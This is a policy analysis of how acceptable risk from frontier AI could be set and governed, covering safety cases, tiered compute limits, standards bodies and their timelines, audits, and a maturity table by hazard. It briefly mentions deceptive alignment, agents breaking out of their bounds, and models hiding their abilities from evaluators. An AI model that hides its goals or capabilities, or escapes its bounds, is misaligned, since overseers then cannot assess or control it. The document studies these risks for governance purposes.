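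A regulator could instead set a fixed limit. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies have to show that their products or plants are safe enough. By contrast, AI companies mostly govern themselves. A developer cannot relax a fixed limit when a competitor gets ahead. But many of the limits in other industries apply to things that inspectors can measure, such as pesticide residues in food, and nobody can measure the chance of extinction in the same way.

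If regulators cannot estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, they could instead limit events that might lead to one, as American nuclear rules do with damage to a reactor core. They could limit how often an automatic stop fails in tests, or how long a model may run after staff receive a serious alert. Inspectors could check whether these limits were met, but not how much each one reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

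Behrens and Özcan also observe that several industries introduced their safety rules only after highly visible accidents. The United States, for example, passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several major failures. This approach cannot work for extinction, though smaller AI accidents could still provide warnings.

Another option is to make the requirements stricter as models become more dangerous. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes five tiers based on three properties of a model. A model has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, strong generality if it can do many kinds of task, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

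| Tier | Model | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk, and a permanent kill switch |
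| RT-4 | Also exceeds a limit on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit for RT-4 is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ a second when the model is running. The ban would last until countries agreed to lift it. About 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the per-second limit. If each chip and its share of the server used 2 kilowatts, the cluster would need about 200 MW, a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The rule would restrict how operators could use the largest existing sites.

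Tiers spare the developers of simple systems unnecessary work, and inspectors can check a limit on computing power more easily than an estimate of extinction risk. But more efficient software could let a developer build an equally capable model below the limit, so Aguirre would allow an international agency to lower it. Below the ban, a safety case for RT-2 or RT-3 must still show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and Aguirre gives no figure for this level.

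He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by getting a safety case approved, for example one showing that its system was narrow or provably safe. The threat of lawsuits might prevent smaller disasters, but since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, it is a weaker deterrent against that risk.

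### Do safety cases help?

A safety case suits an ALARP argument because the developer has to set out its reasoning for others to examine. British nuclear operators have used safety cases formally since 1965, and HSE can require companies in other hazardous industries to use them to show that their controls meet the ALARP test. In AI, OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

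Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly thinks that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason less well, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

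Feakins and colleagues agree that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made. They cite the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. To avoid paper safety, they say, engineers should start the safety case when development begins, use it to guide the design, and update it until the system goes out of service.

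They argue that safety cases for AI have mostly focused on the decision to deploy a finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only a final check on those decisions. An AI developer that only tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has much weaker grounds for calling it safe. If AI safety cases leave out the methods that older industries use, developers also cannot cite the record of those industries as a reason to trust those safety cases.

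This defence works better against Greenblatt's criticism than Leveson's. Collecting evidence throughout development addresses much of Greenblatt's concern, but engineers can remain biased however long they spend on it. One suggested remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Even so, it seems sensible to have an independent critic look for flaws in a safety case, as OpenAI has proposed for training runs.

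The example that Feakins and colleagues give also shows how hard the task is. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". This claim is absolute, so it leaves no room for the residual risk that they say every developer has to accept. They support it with arguments about only two of what they say are many hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that differ from its developer's.

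A developer could defend a more modest claim by listing every credible safeguard it knows of, saying which it has adopted, and giving the cost and reason for each rejection. Suppose it had rejected a £10 million monitoring system. At £2 million a life, the system would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.6 billion, so a reviewer could turn down the safety case without estimating the total risk. If the developer had adopted every safeguard on the list, the reviewer would know that it had done what it could, but not whether the remaining risk was one in a million or one in a hundred.

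## Who writes these standards, and how mature are they?

A company can cite good practice only if a recognised body has written it down. Committees of engineers have written fire and electrical standards for more than a century. Comparable committees for AI began work less than ten years ago, and their documents mostly describe a procedure for managing risk, not a level of safety that a company must reach.

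Four organisations illustrate how a standard gets from proposal to publication:

| Organisation | Who makes the final decision | Who mainly pays | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Experts' employers, membership fees and buyers of standards | About three years |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies, then the European Commission if the standard supports a law | The same groups, plus EU grants | About six years on average |
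| NIST | NIST | US taxpayers | No fixed time |
| NFPA | NFPA's Standards Council, after committee votes | Members' employers and buyers of codes | About two years for a revision |

### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42, set up in 2017. Its members are national bodies such as the British Standards Institution, which send experts from companies, universities and government. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules of procedure, a document can go through six stages:

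| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and several must promise to supply experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft |
| Committee | National bodies comment until they broadly agree |
| Enquiry | National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment |
| Approval | They vote on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes |
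| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

At the enquiry stage, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating countries vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft fails despite having 70 per cent support, because 30 per cent of the votes are against it. This rule encourages drafters to remove anything a sizeable minority opposes, which could easily include a numerical limit on risk.

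ISO reviews each published standard every five years, and IEC reviews its standards at intervals of three to twelve years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*). This pace suits circuit breakers better than AI models, which can change completely between a standard's proposal and its first review.

### Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

EU laws often set general requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, and CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write it. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers.

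CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, can vote on its drafts. In the public enquiry on the committee's quality-management standard, countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner organisations, such as trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

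That standard, EN 18286, is the only one companies can use so far to claim a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is more important for acceptable risk. Work on it began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
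|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | Planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

The later dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives those for prEN 18228 and shows that the draft reached its enquiry almost 15 months late. Germany held its own consultation on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

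The whole programme is late. The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC then put most new AI projects on hold, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The committee also set strict time limits for dealing with comments. The Commission now checks each requested draft before the public enquiry instead of waiting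 for the finished text, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). This can prevent a late rejection, but it takes time. The committee finished its draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025, and the enquiry began five months later.

If the risk-management standard appears on schedule and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will be able to rely on it from about July 2027, five months before the first high-risk rules apply. In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", a substitute for standards that are not ready. The European Parliament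 and the Council have yet to decide on it.

Even if it is published on time, the standard would not set an acceptable level of risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for each remaining risk and for all the remaining risks together. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and it protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the provider's own interests.

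The draft also has little to do with most of what happens in a large AI facility, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and the EU Code of Practice cannot provide a presumption of conformity. One exception is AI that protects the building. The AI Act's preamble gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component, so an AI system that does this could count as high-risk even if the models running in the building do not.

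### NIST and NFPA

NIST staff write a draft, publish it for comment, revise it and decide when it is finished, without needing the agreement of national bodies or companies. This can be faster than an international vote, but NIST depends on the US government for its budget and priorities. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026).

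NIST held a virtual workshop on these standards on 22 and 23 July 2026, the same month it released its draft security analysis, SP 800-239. The organisers came from its Information Technology Laboratory, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the military's supercomputing programme. The agenda from NIST (2026) includes a CAISI talk on a framework for AI data centre security standards and a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders. The SL5 Task Force presented its overlay and a separate adaptation of the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The talks show that several standards are in preparation, but the workshop does not commit NIST to publishing any of them.

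NFPA, by contrast, relies on committees of outside volunteers. Anyone may propose a change to a code, as UL Solutions and ORR Protection Systems have done for NFPA 75. The responsible committee considers the proposals and publishes a first draft, then takes public comments and publishes a second. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the committee in a written ballot. Opponents can challenge the result at a meeting of NFPA's members and then appeal to the Standards Council, which issues the code.

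NFPA limits any one interest group, such as manufacturers, insurers or fire officials, to a third of a committee's voting members. It also publishes proposals with the names of the people who made them, so readers can see when a company asking for wider fire protection also sells it. However, the limit does not guarantee balance, because manufacturers and installers count as separate groups but may both profit from the same requirement.

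### Does industry dominate the committees?

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, filed a complaint against the Commission with the European Ombudsman, saying that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose their clients, and it called for public access to meeting minutes. The case matters because the standards involve more than technical decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the two private organisations drafting them also have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights.

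In its reply, the European Commission argues that the work needs technical expertise, much of it in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk-management draft.

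The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the "independents" are consultants with clients in the AI industry. Counting experts also does not measure their influence, since a company can pay someone to work on a draft full-time while a charity sends someone to an occasional meeting.

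EU grants reduce this imbalance a little. The Commission gives a combined average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The trade unions' share is €366,000. But this money covers the organisations' work on all European standards, from toys to construction products.

CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and the Commission says releasing them would harm the organisations' commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission interprets this as applying only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, when the choices that Corporate Europe Observatory wants to scrutinise have already been made. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho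 asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Publishing committee members' affiliations would be a modest remedy. NFPA already does it, and committees would keep all their experts. The concern that named experts would speak less freely better justifies keeping individual remarks confidential than hiding members' employers.

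Companies also have different interests from one another. They gave 10 of the 19 non-keynote talks at NIST's workshop, and most of those companies sell chips, servers, cloud services or security. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind was on the agenda. Suppliers may gain from strict requirements that developers would have to pay for, so a committee full of company representatives will not always choose the weakest standard.

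### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the standard that AI companies most often cite as proof of good management. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct its failings. The organisation must also define criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. An outside body can check compliance and issue a certificate.

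ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified to it. It applies the general risk-management process of ISO 31000 to AI. When setting risk criteria, an organisation should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine.

Neither standard sets a limit on risk. Both are meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and no single limit would suit both a spell checker and a system that controls a chemical plant. They also use ISO 31000's broad definition of risk, which depends on each organisation's objectives.

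This is reasonable for a general standard, but it limits what a certificate proves. Suppose one developer accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model will cause $1 billion in damage, and another accepts only 1 in a million. Both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the auditor checks that each company has criteria and follows them, not that the criteria are strict enough.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality-management system because it found fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the system. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. CEN has also prepared a European draft of ISO/IEC 42001, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, but adopting an international standard in Europe does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

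*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's general AI framework for developers of large models. Its minimum steps include testing for dangerous abilities and setting limits on tolerable risk before deciding whether to proceed. It also repeats NIST's advice that, if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the developer can manage them. The profile is more specific than the ISO/IEC guidance, but developers still set the limits themselves.

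### Developers' frameworks and international standards

In October 2025, Ziosi, Gealy and 21 other researchers, in a project led by the University of Oxford, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards. They used ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO/IEC guide on safety and the standard for medical devices. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers the management of a whole organisation, and risk is only part of that.

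Unlike the scoring of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, this comparison gives no marks. The researchers went through the steps of risk management and looked for strengths on each side:

| Step | What the standards do better | What the frameworks do better |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Separate managing risk from overseeing it, and require enough resources | Provide for reporting incidents and for outside testing |
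| Risk criteria | Connect criteria to likelihood and consequences | Name specific dangerous abilities |
| Finding risks | Require a broad search and an account of what is unknown | Concentrate on a few catastrophic risks |
| Analysis | Recommend several techniques and an estimate of the risk | Use quick tests to decide when deeper ones are needed |
| Decision | Assess the risk before and after adding safeguards | State options in advance, such as stopping development |
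| Safeguards | Require a plan and a check on the remaining risk | Include measures for AI, such as releasing a model in stages |

Although their vocabulary differs, both kinds of document assign responsibility to senior people, compare results with a threshold and provide for later revision. But some terms are misleading. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while developers use "model evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do. A developer can therefore carry out many model evaluations without deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

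Ziosi and colleagues see the missing connection between test results and harm as a central gap in the frameworks. It is also unclear whether the same level means the same amount of risk in different fields. For example, a company's fourth level for biological weapons may represent a very different danger from its fourth level for automated research.

The general standards do not explicitly require companies to report serious incidents, and they rarely include independent testing. They are also written for systems with a known use. A general-purpose model has no such use, although a developer could define one for its own internal use of the model.

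The researchers recommend combining the two approaches in a future standard. This seems sensible, but they compared only published documents, and they often note that a company may do more internally. Several of them work for standards organisations or for groups that promote AI standards, so they may be more inclined than a developer to value formal procedures. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the comparison was made. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what a standard should include than for judging current practice.

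### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A standard can gain legal force without any change to its wording. In the United States, local authorities can adopt an NFPA code as law, and an inspector can then refuse to let a building open if it doesn't comply. A harmonised European standard remains voluntary even after it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove by other means that it complies with the law. For many companies, that is expensive enough to make the standard almost compulsory.

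Governments can also impose standards as customers. US federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their own systems, and cloud companies must meet a version of the same controls to sell to them. If NIST completes an overlay for AI data centres, agencies could require it in the same way, without a new law. The requirement would not apply to a site that serves only private customers.

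Private contracts can fill part of that gap. A developer that rents a data hall could require its landlord to follow NFPA 855 and report every battery fault. Contracts are especially useful where several companies share a site, because they can specify who must act in an emergency. But neighbours are not parties to the lease, and the developer and landlord can agree to waive a requirement that would have protected those neighbours.

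Insurers often impose standards as a condition of cover. FM, a large property insurer, publishes its own engineering guidance for data centres and lithium-ion batteries. An insurer that would have to pay for a destroyed data hall has good reason to inspect it, but less reason to care about losses the policy does not cover, such as harm from a stolen model.

After an accident, a court may use a standard to decide whether a company was negligent. Ignoring a recognised standard usually counts against the company, but following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these tugs' owners liable. An AI developer could also be negligent for leaving out an available safeguard, even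 if none of its competitors used it.

Companies sometimes ask legislators to turn voluntary company commitments into law. On 5 November 2026, two days after US elections in which voters approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure, OpenAI published commitments for its data centres. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company will pay for the power and grid upgrades its sites need and use less electricity when demand is high. OpenAI wants laws that require developers to cover their electricity costs and that limit their use of secrecy agreements with local officials, but it asks for incentives rather than a requirement to cut demand at peak times. The commitments respond mainly to complaints about cost and secrecy, so they would do little to prevent a fire or a theft.

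### Outside audits and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to hire an outside auditor. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, which other outsiders usually cannot. But if the company promised only to "consider" stronger safeguards, it can pass the audit without adding any.

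California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone sued it for injury or property damage caused by the model. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval would be a safeguard only if officials could recognise a lenient certifier before an accident.

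AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by auditors. This could help exclude dishonest auditors, but the rest would still need a technical standard to judge a model against.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force than any of these bills would have if enacted. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super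 Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The accord was one reason OpenAI gave four outside groups access to its systems in November. If a company published its promises under the accord and then broke them, a consumer-protection agency might treat the promises as deceptive, depending on their exact wording.

### Maturity by hazard

The table below rates the standards for each hazard in early December 2026. A published standard is a finished document written for that hazard. A numerical criterion is a figure that an inspector could use to pass or fail a site or model. Outside assessment means a check by someone independent of the operator. The evidence column covers whether the measures work, not whether the hazard is real. Legal force means an authority can penalise a company for not complying.

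| Hazard | Published standard | Numerical criterion | Outside assessment | Evidence that it works | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, battery and cooling accidents | Yes, several | Yes for equipment, but no limit on deaths | Inspectors and test laboratories | Good for single products, weaker for whole sites | Binding where a law adopts the code |
| Grid disturbances | Voluntary guideline; first mandatory standards await approval | Yes for the grid, but ride-through limits for sites are still pending | Grid companies study new connections | Good records of past events, but no results yet from the new rules | Some regional rules; no national standard in the US |
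| Theft and sabotage | ETSI's specification; the NIST and SL5 documents are drafts | No; levels describe the attacker | Available for general security standards | Mostly expert judgement | None for the AI-specific documents |
| Agents acting outside their bounds | None specific to this hazard | Only companies' own limits, such as 30 minutes to resolve an alert | By invitation | Break-out tests and a few real incidents | No specific rule; California requires a published framework that covers internal use |
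| Misuse of models | General AI standards and the EU Code, but no harmonised standard | None that applies across companies | The EU AI Office reviews reports; other checks are mostly by invitation | Tests of ability, with little proof of harm prevented | EU duties and California's disclosure law |
| Loss of control | The same general documents as for misuse | None | The same as for misuse | Very little, partly because a model may hide its abilities | The same as for misuse |
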